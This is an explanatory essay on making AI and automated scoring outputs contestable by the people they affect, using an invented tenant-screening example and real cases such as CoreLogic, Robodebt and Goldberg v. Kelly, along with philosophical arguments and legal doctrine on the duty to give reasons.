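# Designing AI outputs that the people they affect can contest

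## The people affected by an AI output, and a worked example

Organisations use AI-generated scores, rankings, warnings and written statements about people to choose tenants, grant loans, check benefit claims and answer questions. Some of these outputs are wrong. Contestation means challenging an output after it has been given so that someone reviews or reverses it, and an AI system is contestable to the extent that people can do this in practice. Most work on the idea comes from public law, design research and the study of how people use computers, according to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025). The article cites the legal scholar Marco Almada, who wrote in 2019 that a contestable system should let "users and third parties" seek human intervention in an automated decision.

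Contesting an AI output is harder for third parties than for users, who at least know that the system exists. A rejected tenant may never have seen the software that scored her, and a person may never learn that a chatbot described them falsely to someone else.

### Who the parties are

The *developer* builds the system. The *operator* is the organisation or person that runs it and acts on its output (the EU's AI Act also uses the word for developers and importers). The *user* enters the request and reads the output. An *affected person* is anyone the output has consequences for, whether or not they use the system or know about it. If the operator makes a decision about an affected person, that person is the *decision subject*. A child who loses their apartment because of a decision about their parent, the tenant, is an affected person but not a decision subject.

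In a bank loan, a few parties can fill all these roles. A large bank that builds its own scoring model is both developer and operator, and a customer who applies through the bank's app is both user and decision subject. At a branch, the loan officer is the user and the customer never sees the screen. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, also counts the applicant's family and friends and other banks among the parties to a loan system.

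In benefit claims, the roles usually belong to different parties. A public agency operates the system, a caseworker enters the file and the claimant is the decision subject. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm to allot hours of home care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 real disputes, reports that nearly half of the recipients lost a substantial part of their hours. A relative who provides the missing care is also affected, though the agency has no reason to write to her.

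A chatbot's false statement about a stranger has no decision subject at all. The stranger did not ask the question and took no part in the conversation, and nobody has decided anything about her, at least until the user acts on the answer. Air Canada's well-known chatbot dispute was simpler in this respect, because the customer whom the chatbot misled was also its user and knew which company to complain to. (The airline replied, Pi and colleagues note, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions".)

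| Case | Developer | Operator | User | Decision subject | Others affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant score | Screening company | Landlord | Leasing agent | Applicant | Her child |
| Loan through a bank's app | Bank | Bank | Applicant | Applicant | Her family |
| Benefit claim | Agency or contractor | Agency | Caseworker | Claimant | Relatives who give care |
| Chatbot's statement about a stranger | AI company | AI company | Whoever asks | None | The stranger |

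In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, about an apartment in Connecticut, each role belonged to a different party. CoreLogic made CrimSAFE, a program that searches criminal records by criteria the landlord sets. WinnResidential, the property manager, operated it. The manager on site saw only the words "Record(s) Found". The decision subject was Mikhail Arroyo, who had a traumatic brain injury. His mother and legal conservator, Carmen Arroyo, contested the decision because she wanted a larger apartment so that he could live with her. CrimSAFE filters records by fixed rules, so it is cruder than most of what people now call AI, but the roles are divided in the same way.

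The judges held that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, because WinnResidential chose which offences counted, how far back to look and whether to reject. WinnResidential had denied knowing the facts behind the record, which CoreLogic held, because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. Both positions may have been honest, but they left Carmen Arroyo with no company that both knew the details and accepted responsibility for the decision. Developers do not always win this point. Pi and colleagues report that a court rejected the argument by Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, that it merely supplied a tool to employers.

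### From a file to a score, and from a score to a decision

A score is a number that software computes from the facts in a file. The developer chooses which facts count and sets their weights, either by hand or by fitting them to records of past tenants or borrowers. The operator usually chooses the threshold, which is the lowest score that gets a yes. In a statement included in *Digital Denials* (2023), a report by the National Consumer Law Center, a US legal advocacy group, one property manager said that CoreLogic sent a number, staff compared it with a preset "approved" number, and anyone who fell short got a letter with CoreLogic's contact details. The staff knew only that the applicant's score was too low.

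An invented case makes the arithmetic visible. A landlord buys a tenant score from a screening company, which computes it like this:

score = 40 + 10 × (income ÷ rent) − 25 if there is an eviction record + 2 × (years in current job)

The landlord accepts applicants who score 60 or more. One applicant, who has a young child, earns three times the rent and has held her job for four years. She has never been evicted, but the company's file on her contains an eviction record that belongs to another woman with the same name.

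| | Base | Income ÷ rent | Eviction record | Job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File with the namesake's record | 40 | +30 | −25 | +8 | 53 | Refusal |
| Correct file | 40 | +30 | 0 | +8 | 78 | Acceptance |

She misses the threshold by 7 points because a false entry took 25 points off her score. The software added correctly, so an engineer who checked the sum would miss the error, which is in her file. The screening company set the penalty and the landlord set the cut-off, so her rejection depended on choices by two different parties. If the landlord's cut-off had been 50, she would have moved in with the namesake's record still on file, and probably none of them would have noticed.

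*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) distinguishes a system's output from its outcome, the situation that follows. Here the output is 53, and the outcome is that a mother and child don't get the home they applied for, though the formula includes nothing about the child.

Mistaken identity is a known problem in real tenant reports. In a 2023 National Consumer Law Center survey of lawyers, counsellors and other advocates, 43% of the 152 who answered the question had seen a client face a barrier because of someone else's criminal record. The figure counts advocates rather than tenants, so we can infer little from it about how many tenants are affected, and the center notes that no rigorous study of the error rate exists. The cause is often loose matching. In an enforcement action against RealPage, US regulators found that some screening firms required an exact match only on the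 last name and accepted close matches on the first name and date of birth.

Eviction records have problems too. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused TransUnion's screening business of letting the same eviction case appear several times and failing to keep sealed cases out of reports. Under a proposed settlement, the business was to pay $11 million to people affected by its practices.

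The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, once advised that matching records by name alone violates the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on background and credit reports. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents, and *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, lists the name-matching opinion among them. The CFPB did not dispute the opinion's reasoning in the notice, and the Act is still in force.

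### Why the operator's tools do not reach her

Scoring software often comes with controls, but only for people with a login. A dashboard shows the leasing agent the score, an override button lets the agent accept someone who scored below the threshold, and a log records which data was used and who did what.

Override buttons can help operators correct errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline where a computing error had made some of the displayed risk scores wrong. Call workers still referred around 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores for investigation. Among cases with similar displayed scores, they were much more likely to refer those whose true score was higher, evidently because they were using other information. But the families took no part in this, and an override works only when the operator already has the information that exposes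 the error. In the tenant's case, the landlord has no such information. Only the applicant knows that the eviction is not hers, and she cannot override the output.

The operator's staff may also have little ability to contest an output. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) draws on work by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman to argue that a reviewer needs access to the reasons for an output and the authority to act on them. Many landlords lack the reasons. *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), by TechEquity, a group that studies the technology industry's effects on housing, includes a survey of about 400 Californian landlords, 38% of whom never received the underlying reports on an applicant. Shelterforce (2025) likewise describes tools that give only a score or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Staff may also lack authority. The National Consumer Law Center describes a Massachusetts lawsuit in which a housing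 provider said that staff took no appeals and could not override the screening result.

### The steps of a challenge

To turn 53 into 78 and get the apartment, the applicant has to do six things:

1. Learn that the landlord used a score.
2. Find out who holds it.
3. Obtain the grounds.
4. Argue that the result is wrong.
5. Get a hearing from someone with the power to change it.
6. See that the correction reaches everyone who relies on the file.

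Diakopoulos gives a comparable six-step account. A person discovers the harm, asks for an explanation, considers whether a challenge is worthwhile and makes an argument; the system or its operator may respond with a justification, and then someone rules on the dispute. Diakopoulos calls his account idealised, since real operators may deny responsibility, withhold information or stall. An earlier model by Lyons and colleagues, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises, also includes a notice telling people that they may contest. Both accounts assume that the person already knows whom to argue with, and both stop at the ruling, but the tenant has work to do before and after these steps.

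A refusal based on an automated score may not look automated. US landlords who reject someone because of a screening report must name the company that supplied it in an adverse action notice, as The Markup's *What can you do if your tenant background report is wrong* (2020) explains. WinnResidential sent the Arroyos such a letter, but it never arrived, and they learned of the refusal from the on-site manager. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025) reports that 3% of roughly 2,200 tenants surveyed in three states could name the company that had screened them. Many of the others had presumably got their apartments and never received a notice, so the share may be somewhat higher among refused applicants.

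**Finding who has the information.** The landlord has the score, the screening company has the formula and the file, and a data broker may have sold the company the court record. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls the effect of this split on people who need an answer "accountability shadows." One renter complained to the CFPB that the leasing agent said the screening company had made the decision, while the screening company said in its letter that the property manager had.

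Expertise does not necessarily help people contest an output. In CalMatters' *People — not computers — should be deciding* (2026), Dillon Forst, a former mortgage banker, described an application that stalled while he and his wife were expecting a child. They had an approval email and signed lease documents, and an employee had admitted a calculation error, but they were still trying to find out who could fix it. Forst could check the income figures by hand but could not inspect the software, so it is unclear whether a program or a person made the mistake.

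Screening companies must send a free report to anyone whom a landlord has refused because of one, but The Markup warns that they usually run reports afresh, so the copy may differ from what the landlord saw. Carmen Arroyo could not get her son's report. CoreLogic first demanded a power of attorney, which he lacked the capacity to grant. It later agreed to accept her conservatorship certificate if the copy showed the court's seal, but neither of her copies did. The Second Circuit reversed the trial court and found no violation in this. WinnResidential finally told her, about eight months after the refusal, that the record was a pending shoplifting charge. The invented tenant has an easier route because she can ask for her own file. She will find an eviction in it that she does not recognise, but the file may not show that the eviction took 25 points off her score.

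**Arguing.** The tenant can dispute the facts or the rule. Diakopoulos gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income. The applicant may reply that the bank has her debts wrong, or that a norm of fair lending should outweigh the bank's policy. The tenant could likewise argue that the eviction belongs to someone else, and a court file with a different date of birth might settle that. She could also argue that 25 points is too much for any eviction. She would need this second argument if the eviction were hers, but a leasing agent is much less likely to accept it.

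The National Consumer Law Center asked advocates what landlords do when a tenant disputes a screening report while an application is pending. Of the 139 who answered, 86% had seen landlords ignore the dispute and reject the tenant or rent to someone else, and 17% had seen landlords wait for the outcome. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and they mostly meet tenants who are already in trouble, so the survey may overstate how often landlords ignore disputes. Their explanation, that landlords in a tight market can easily find another applicant, is still plausible. A Virginia lawyer added that some property software won't let staff open an account for a tenant whom the screening program has not accepted.

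**Passing the correction on.** If the screening company agrees that the eviction is not the invented tenant's, it must delete the entry, recompute her score and tell the landlord, who must reopen her application while the apartment is still empty. Two thirds of the advocates who answered a question about corrected reports had seen the home go to someone else in the meantime, and 18% had seen a landlord reconsider the tenant for the same home. The Arroyos got their apartment in June 2017, nearly fourteen months after the refusal and ten days after a hearing before the state's human rights commission. The invented tenant's correction must also reach the source of the record. If a data broker sold her namesake's record to several screening companies, the next landlord's software can still return a score of 53.

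## What it means to contest an output, and why people should be able to

The tenant whose file contains a namesake's eviction could accept her score of 53 and try to raise it. Under the screening company's formula, she would reach the landlord's threshold of 60 if she earned 3.7 times the rent or stayed in her job for another three and a half years. This is *recourse*, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. She could instead say that the eviction is not hers and demand a new score, which is *contestation*. The advice about her income and job would be accurate, and following it would probably get her an apartment eventually, but she would spend years making up for another woman's eviction.

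### Contestation and its neighbours

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, where a person wants to change a future decision, from contestation, where they want to change a past one. The evidence can concern the past or the future, so someone could cite a policy change due next year as a ground for revoking last month's refusal.

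Recourse is also cooperative, because the person accepts the decision as sound and the operator helps them do better. A person who contests a decision suspects an error, and an operator that might lose trust or face a lawsuit has some reason to hide it, so contestation is adversarial.

A person may need different information to contest a decision than to get a better one next time. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hiring model would have accepted an applicant called Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. Both statements are *counterfactual explanations*, which give changed inputs that would have led the system to a different output. An employer could truthfully tell Kenji only about the year of experience. He would then know how to improve his chances, but not that he had grounds to object. The inputs that matter for contestation are often ones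 that people can't easily change, such as race or age, so they are useless as advice.

Recourse still depends partly on contestation. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that long-term planning is rational only for people who are reasonably confident they can get mistakes corrected. The tenant might work three and a half years to gain 7 points and then lose 25 after being mistaken for a second namesake.

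Justifying a model's use is a separate task from contesting an output, since it concerns everyone the model might score. Developers and operators carry the burden of proof, and they meet it by testing the model's overall performance. When someone contests an output, on Huang and Grote's account, the person the decision is about has to find the error. A model that is right 95% of the time may pass every reasonable test, but someone it gets wrong still has a complaint. Evidence that a model is unreliable is a good reason to re-examine a particular refusal, but it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

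Explanations help people contest, but a person can contest without one. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Each application involved a personality test, and every employer turned him down without an explanation. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this small piece of evidence about the score to file a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that handles job discrimination. A person can also have an explanation and still be unable to contest. As Vredenburgh points out, knowing why the state denied your benefits won't overturn the denial if there is no appeals process.

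### A narrow definition and a wide one

For Huang and Grote, a decision is contestable if the person subject to it receives information that would support a demand to have it "revoked", a term they use loosely to include review, correction and a rerun of the procedure. This person is a layperson, perhaps with expert help, and for simplicity they assume that no human took part in the decision. Besides an explanation, the information could be a figure for how uncertain the model was about an applicant, if it helped her case.

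They contrast this with the much wider definition that the design researchers Alfrink and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which a contestable system is open to human intervention throughout its life, including during development. A tenants' union could then contest the 25-point penalty for evictions before any landlord had bought the score.

Huang and Grote object that the wide definition includes questions about whether to use the model, which require different information from questions about a single output. A study of how well the score predicts unpaid rent can't show whether the eviction in the tenant's file is actually theirs. The wide definition could also let a company call its product contestable because it consulted tenants during development, even if a refused applicant had nobody to write to.

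The narrow definition also leaves out several cases. When a chatbot makes a false statement about a stranger, there is no decision to revoke, and the tenant's child is not the decision subject. The definition also doesn't cover decisions a caseworker makes after reading a score. Huang and Grote set that case aside as harder, since the caseworker might misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one. They also treat legal safeguards as background conditions, so a tenant with a perfect court file would, oddly, seem to have contestability in their sense even if no one were obliged to read the file.

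A definition somewhere between these works best for people who did not ask for an output. Like the narrow definition, it focuses on an output already given. It covers anyone the output affects and includes a hearing as part of what they need.

### How much evidence a challenge needs

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the *trigger* standard if it is enough to start a review, and the *overturn* standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition requires only the trigger standard, which means showing a serious possibility of error. How much evidence that takes depends on the law or practice. The tenant might meet it by showing that she lived in another city at the time of the eviction. The court file, which gives another woman's date of birth, might then be enough to overturn the refusal.

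Reviewing a decision can require much less evidence than reversing it. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50, 60% (30 people) have a document that casts doubt on their refusal, as do 6% of the other 950 (57 people). So 30 of the 87 people with the document, or about a third, were wrongly refused. That seems too few to reverse a decision on the document alone, but plenty to justify reviewing the case.

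An operator that demands conclusive proof before reviewing a case turns away all 87 people. Many of them could get such proof only through a review, because the operator or its supplier holds the records. With a low threshold for review, the operator has to reopen 57 sound refusals to find 30 unsound ones. A review also helps little if the decision takes effect in the meantime, as when a landlord lets the apartment to someone else while the tenant's dispute is pending.

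### What a challenge can be aimed at

People can contest the facts in the file, the inference from those facts to their own case, the rule or threshold, or the use of the system at all. The tenant could make any of these arguments:

| Target | What she might argue | Evidence she would need | Who gains if she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The eviction is another woman's | The court file | Mainly the tenant |
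| Inference | The eviction is mine, but it followed the sale of the building and says nothing about whether I pay rent | Papers from the case | Mainly the tenant |
| Rule or threshold | 25 points is too much for any eviction, or 60 is too high a bar | Data on how people with evictions behave as tenants later | Every applicant with an eviction or a low score |
| Use of the system | Landlords should not choose tenants by score | Evidence about scoring as a whole | Every applicant |

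Challenges to the facts are the easiest to understand. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records give an outdated ratio of debt to income. They illustrate a faulty inference with Yaojun, a vegan whose hospital uses a model that predicts he is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern is sensible, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. His recorded diet is accurate and the model may be reliable overall, but the inference does not fit him. To contest the prediction on these grounds, he would need to know quite a lot of medicine.

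Behm's complaint was about a rule. To win, he would have had to show that a better test score would have got him an interview, that his disorder lowered the score, and that the disorder had little bearing on the work.

Teachers in Washington, D.C. challenged whether a system should be used at all. In 2009 the city introduced IMPACT, a model for rating teachers that informed decisions to fire them. Vredenburgh recounts that the teachers could find nobody to explain the results. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

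Some cases fit more than one target. Australia's "Robodebt" system looked for people who had received too much in welfare benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. If a fruit picker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the system would credit her with $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no work and properly claimed benefits, and might send her a debt notice. Her annual income is correct, but she could argue that the inference fails for her because her work is seasonal. But so many people on benefits have irregular work that the same argument becomes an objection to the rule. If the agency treats her complaint as a one-off, it may cancel her debt and go on sending notices to everyone else.

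### Errors, and whether challenges are the way to catch them

Vredenburgh sets three conditions for a right. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only tolerable burdens. She applies these conditions to a right to explanation, which most philosophers in this debate argue about, but they also work for a right to contest.

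The most obvious reason to let people contest outputs is to avoid mistakes. A tenant knows when an eviction on her screening report isn't hers, but the landlord and screening company don't. People who benefit from a mistake rarely complain, so challenges will mostly correct wrongful refusals.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that an explanation is occasionally the only thing that would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. Huang and Grote suggest that some errors could be remedied with less effort by showing people like Aisha their records and asking whether they are correct. This would work well for the tenant too, and operators should probably do it whatever rights people have. It would not help Yaojun, whose recorded diet is accurate. Whether the remaining cases are rare is an empirical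 question, and nobody has rigorously measured the error rate in tenant screening.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, would judge automated systems by their outcomes instead. She argues that if a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, without working out how it reached each decision. This is a good way to find patterns, but an audit could establish that 5% of refusals were wrong without showing that the tenant's was one of them. Taylor says it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve fairness and individual autonomy.

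Some outcomes are also impossible to observe. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the example of a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because software predicts a new arrest. Nobody can then find out what the defendant would have done if released. Lazar uses the case to answer the claim that accuracy matters more than explanation, as it may when a patient prefers an unexplained treatment that works better. Doctors can run trials and generally want what their patients want, but a landlord never learns whether a refused tenant would have paid, and has little reason to care about the tenant's interests.

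### Respect, and the double standard

Even a perfectly accurate operator might owe people a hearing. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates those duties. If they are right, a landlord who ignores the tenant's objection may wrong her even if he had another good reason to refuse her.

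Taylor doubts that it makes sense to demand reasons from a machine, and compares this to asking a cloud why it rained on her. She anticipates the reply that the operator has the duty to give reasons. A system may reflect its company's reasons, she says, but companies usually keep those secret. She also accepts that people could reasonably ask a company for reasons if it opened up its procedures. This secrecy is a policy that the company or the law can change.

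A different objection is that people hold machines to a stricter standard than they hold each other. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that an applicant's clothes may sway a loan officer, who then gives a respectable reason for her decision and believes it herself. People don't ask to examine her brain. The paper concludes that an automated decision needs only the kind of explanation that people give each other, such as "Mary stayed in because she is saving for a house", and that demands to inspect a model's inner workings often go too far. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* breaks the argument into two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and if so, the call for more transparency is mistaken.

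Both premises are open to challenge. Lazar answers the comparison with humans by arguing that institutions can explain a decision without looking into the decision-maker's mind. They can say what evidence they used, which procedure they followed and whether they treated like cases alike. A landlord who has only a score may be unable to say what evidence was used. As for the second premise, human and algorithmic decisions might both be too opaque. *Explanation and agency* (2022) defends a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect us and that we don't understand, whoever or whatever makes them. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further, arguing that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations. One plausible reason is scale, since a flawed model can affect every branch that uses it, while a prejudiced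 loan officer affects only one.

The double-standard argument does little to weaken the case for a right to contest. Zerilli and colleagues regard the power to have decisions reviewed as part of the rule of law, and they support some right to explanation, disputing only its form. They also argue that correcting false information in a machine is easier than correcting prejudice in a person. Once the screening company deletes the eviction, the tenant's score goes to 78 immediately, while a landlord who has read the word "eviction" next to her name may go on distrusting her.

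### Self-advocacy, and the people least able to use it

Vredenburgh bases the right she defends on what she calls *informed self-advocacy*. People need to be able to put their interests to those who make the rules, plan their lives around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account when something goes wrong. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because he never learns the charge or how the court works. The need is greatest in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare agencies and much of the labour market. Housing surely belongs on the list too, since a tenant can't turn down every landlord.

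Self-advocacy takes work, and Vredenburgh says that most "other versions of Kyle" whose fathers were not lawyers would never have filed a complaint. She uses the point to argue that people need explanations as well as evidence, but it also counts against relying on individual rights. A right that takes time, confidence and legal knowledge to use will do least for people who lack them, as many of the people refused by automated systems do. An operator could also point to its appeals form as proof of fairness even if hardly anyone managed to use it.

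She proposes free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to call about a missing signature or document. An adviser who sees many such notices can spot a pattern that no single claimant could. Huang and Grote likewise want caseworkers to help people question a model, but they admit that this is expensive and don't settle how much cost is tolerable.

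This reply is convincing only if someone pays for the advisers. Without them, the burden on individuals is a serious objection to making contestation the main safeguard, but a weaker one to having the right at all, because removing the right wouldn't help other people like Kyle and would also stop Behm from contesting. Vredenburgh accepts that reducing the need for self-advocacy is sometimes better. For example, a wrong score would matter less if there were more decent apartments.

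### Legitimate power, and what it costs institutions

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. He argues that good ends are not enough to justify power, just as being wise does not justify a dictator's rule. The right people must also hold it and use it in the right way. Among other things, someone who faces an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and mount a defence, and the people affected or their representatives should be able to challenge those in charge.

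This is a strong argument for contestation in government. It applies less clearly to the tenant's landlord, because Lazar's strictest standards apply where the stakes are high and someone is using power to govern. A landlord with a few apartments hardly governs anyone, though a screening company whose scores determine who can rent across a whole city comes closer to governing.

Lazar also thinks that decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community, and that showing how a system works in general may be enough. Citizens could then conclude that tenant scoring was legitimate overall while this tenant still had the wrong eviction on her record. His requirement that people be able to defend themselves would help her more than his argument about explanation.

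*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" differently, to mean people's belief that power is rightfully exercised. Accurate systems can lack it, and Abiri recommends a second look with accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. Aiming for belief is risky, because a polite appeals process that never changes anything might produce it too. His insistence on redress guards against this. He also warns that better procedure can't give a private company public authority. An appeals board may make a platform's rulings fairer, but it doesn't settle why the platform should make the rules.

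Taylor's main practical objection is that a right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries or bank managers, and would mean overhauling banking, medicine, policing and much else. Karlan and Kugelberg add that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions elsewhere in public policy.

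Vredenburgh replies that operators need only give the general rules and the reasons for them, and that some laws already require similar disclosures. US lenders, for instance, must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them. She reports that in the Robodebt case, publicity about the averaging method let people correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case. Huang and Grote add that the critics' alternatives also have a drawback, because they leave the individual with nothing to do.

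The expense also depends on what the person is contesting. The screening company has to check a court record to find out whose eviction is in the tenant's file. Defending the 25-point penalty would require evidence about how people with evictions behave as tenants, and the company might have to reveal a formula it would rather keep from competitors. Taylor's objection is strong against a right to demand all of that for every refusal, but very weak against a right to have someone check the name and date of birth.

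## The legal duty to give reasons

In law, *reasons* are the grounds that a decision-maker states for a decision and is held to. If the landlord wrote to the tenant that he had turned her down because of an eviction record, he would be giving a reason, and she could reply that the eviction was another woman's. An engineer's account of how the software produced the number 53 from her file is an explanation rather than a reason, because it doesn't commit the landlord to any grounds for his decision.

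Reasons help people decide whether a decision is worth challenging, and they give a court something to review. Having to give reasons may also make officials more careful, since a caseworker who must explain a refusal in writing may notice that she has no good reason for it. This benefit is hard to verify, because officials can also learn to write letters that survive review without deciding more carefully. Administrative Law Matters' *Administrative Law Values IV* also argues that giving reasons respects individual dignity and makes people more willing to accept a decision.

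Nearly all the case law concerns public bodies, because judges developed it to control the use of public power. Private firms generally have to give reasons only where a statute requires it. A US public housing authority that finds an applicant ineligible must tell her the basis for its decision and offer her an informal hearing. A private landlord who uses the same screening company may owe her only an adverse action notice, which need not give the landlord's specific reasons. According to a Federal Reserve document on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the notice must state that the screening company did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it.

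### When English public bodies owe reasons, and how full they must be

The leading English case is *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Stephen Doody and three other men were serving life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary, the minister then in charge of prisons, had set the number of years each man would serve as punishment before being considered for release. He would not tell them why he had chosen 15 years for one man and 11 for another. The men wanted his reasons so that they could look for errors of fact or reasoning to raise with him or with a court.

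Lord Mustill accepted that English law had no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, but he held that fairness required them here. The most important thing in a prisoner's life is how long he will be detained, and other prisoners routinely learned the reasons for their sentences. These men received only a review date. Lord Mustill said of their position, "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." He also held that the right to judicial review required reasons, because a prisoner who had only the facts of the crime and a number of years had virtually no means of telling whether the decision had gone astray.

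The minister had argued that each man knew what he had done and could work out the rest. Lord Mustill replied that a prisoner knew what material had been before the court but not what the judge and the minister had made of it. An operator could make the minister's argument to someone who has seen her own file, but it would fail in the same way, because the file doesn't show how much each entry counted toward the decision.

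The prisoners also won the right to know the gist of the trial judges' advice before the minister decided. Otherwise he might rely on a supposed fact that they could have disproved. This kind of disclosure would help the tenant more than reasons, which come after the decision. If the landlord had told her about the eviction before refusing her, she could have sent him the court file while the apartment was still empty.

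English judges don't find a duty to give reasons in every case. *Reasons*, a set of case notes from Oxford University Press, describes a college's challenge to a rating that a funding council had given it without reasons. Mr Justice Sedley held that some decisions routinely call for reasons because of their nature and impact, while others call for them only if something else triggers the duty, such as a result so odd that it needs explaining. He put the rating in the second group, did not think it odd enough to require reasons, and let it stand.

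When public bodies must give reasons, the standard is fairly modest. In *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany woman, had lived since 1985 in a mobile home on protected land without planning permission. A planning inspector granted her personal permission to stay because she was seriously ill, had no other site to go to and was a "gipsy", the term the law then used. The local council complained that he had not explained his decision fully enough. The House of Lords held that his reasons were adequate, so Mrs Porter kept her permission.

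In Lord Brown's summary of the law, reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must let the reader understand why the decision-maker decided as he did and what he concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", including how he resolved any issue of law or fact. They can be brief and need not deal with every point. The detail required depends on the nature of the issues, and the importance of the case does not raise the standard. A challenger must also show that the inadequate reasons caused her substantial prejudice.

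The same line of cases also protects some people who are not decision subjects. Lord Brown quoted an earlier speech by Lord Bridge, who accepted that someone opposing a development could suffer prejudice if the reasons for allowing it were too obscure. At least in planning law, a neighbour or campaign group can therefore complain about the reasons given for a decision on someone else's application.

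### What due process requires in the United States

The US Constitution forbids states from depriving people of property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare payments. New York City already sent people a letter with reasons before stopping their payments and let them ask in writing for a review, but they could not appear in person or question witnesses until the payments had stopped.

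The Court required a hearing before welfare payments were cut off, because someone who depends on them may have nothing to live on while waiting. The agency had to notify the recipient of its detailed reasons and let her present evidence orally and confront adverse witnesses. An impartial official then had to state the reasons for the decision and indicate the evidence behind it, but did not have to write a full legal opinion. One of the plaintiffs, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction. He maintained that he did not use drugs, which he could not have usefully argued without knowing the city's reason.

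Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to require a hearing before the government stopped disability benefits. It pointed out that these benefits do not depend on financial need and that the disputes turn mostly on medical evidence, which people can submit in writing. The judgment tells courts to weigh these factors when someone asks for more procedure:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
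- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how far the extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

An invented example shows why reasons usually do better than hearings in this balance. Suppose software leads an agency to stop payments to 10,000 people a year, 800 of them by mistake. Giving specific reasons adds $10 to the cost of each letter, or $100,000 in all, and enables 300 of the 800 to get the mistake corrected in time. That is about $333 for each wrongful cut-off avoided. Hearings for everyone cost another $4 million and prevent 200 more wrongful cut-offs, at $20,000 each. The letters are easy to justify. Whether the hearings are worth it depends on how much people lose while they wait, which is roughly the point on which *Goldberg* and *Mathews* differ. Judges do not literally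 make this calculation, and they rarely have the figures for it.

### Why reasons invented later do not count

Stated reasons would be of little use if a public body could replace them with better ones after being sued. The main American authority against this is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission, which regulates US financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought some of its preferred shares. The Commission approved a plan that denied these shares the treatment given to all other preferred shares. It had found no fraud, and based its order on rules that it believed courts had already set for trustees.

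The Supreme Court read the precedents and found no such rule. The Commission then offered a stronger argument, that its long experience with reorganisations showed how much managers could influence the timing and terms. The Court would not uphold the order on this ground, because the Commission had not relied on it when issuing the order. Congress had given that judgment to the agency, and judges could not make it on the agency's behalf. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that this is unusual. Courts regularly uphold laws for reasons Congress never gave, and appeal courts can affirm a ruling that a lower court reached on the wrong ground.

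Under this rule, someone contesting a decision only has to rebut the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. If an agency stops her benefits because of undeclared income and she proves that the income belonged to someone with the same name, its lawyers cannot save the decision by arguing that her savings were too high. She may still lose, because the agency can issue a new decision based on her savings, though it then has to defend that ground openly and she can answer it. The Chenery case itself went back to the Commission after the 1943 ruling. *SEC v. Chenery Corp* records that the Commission "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

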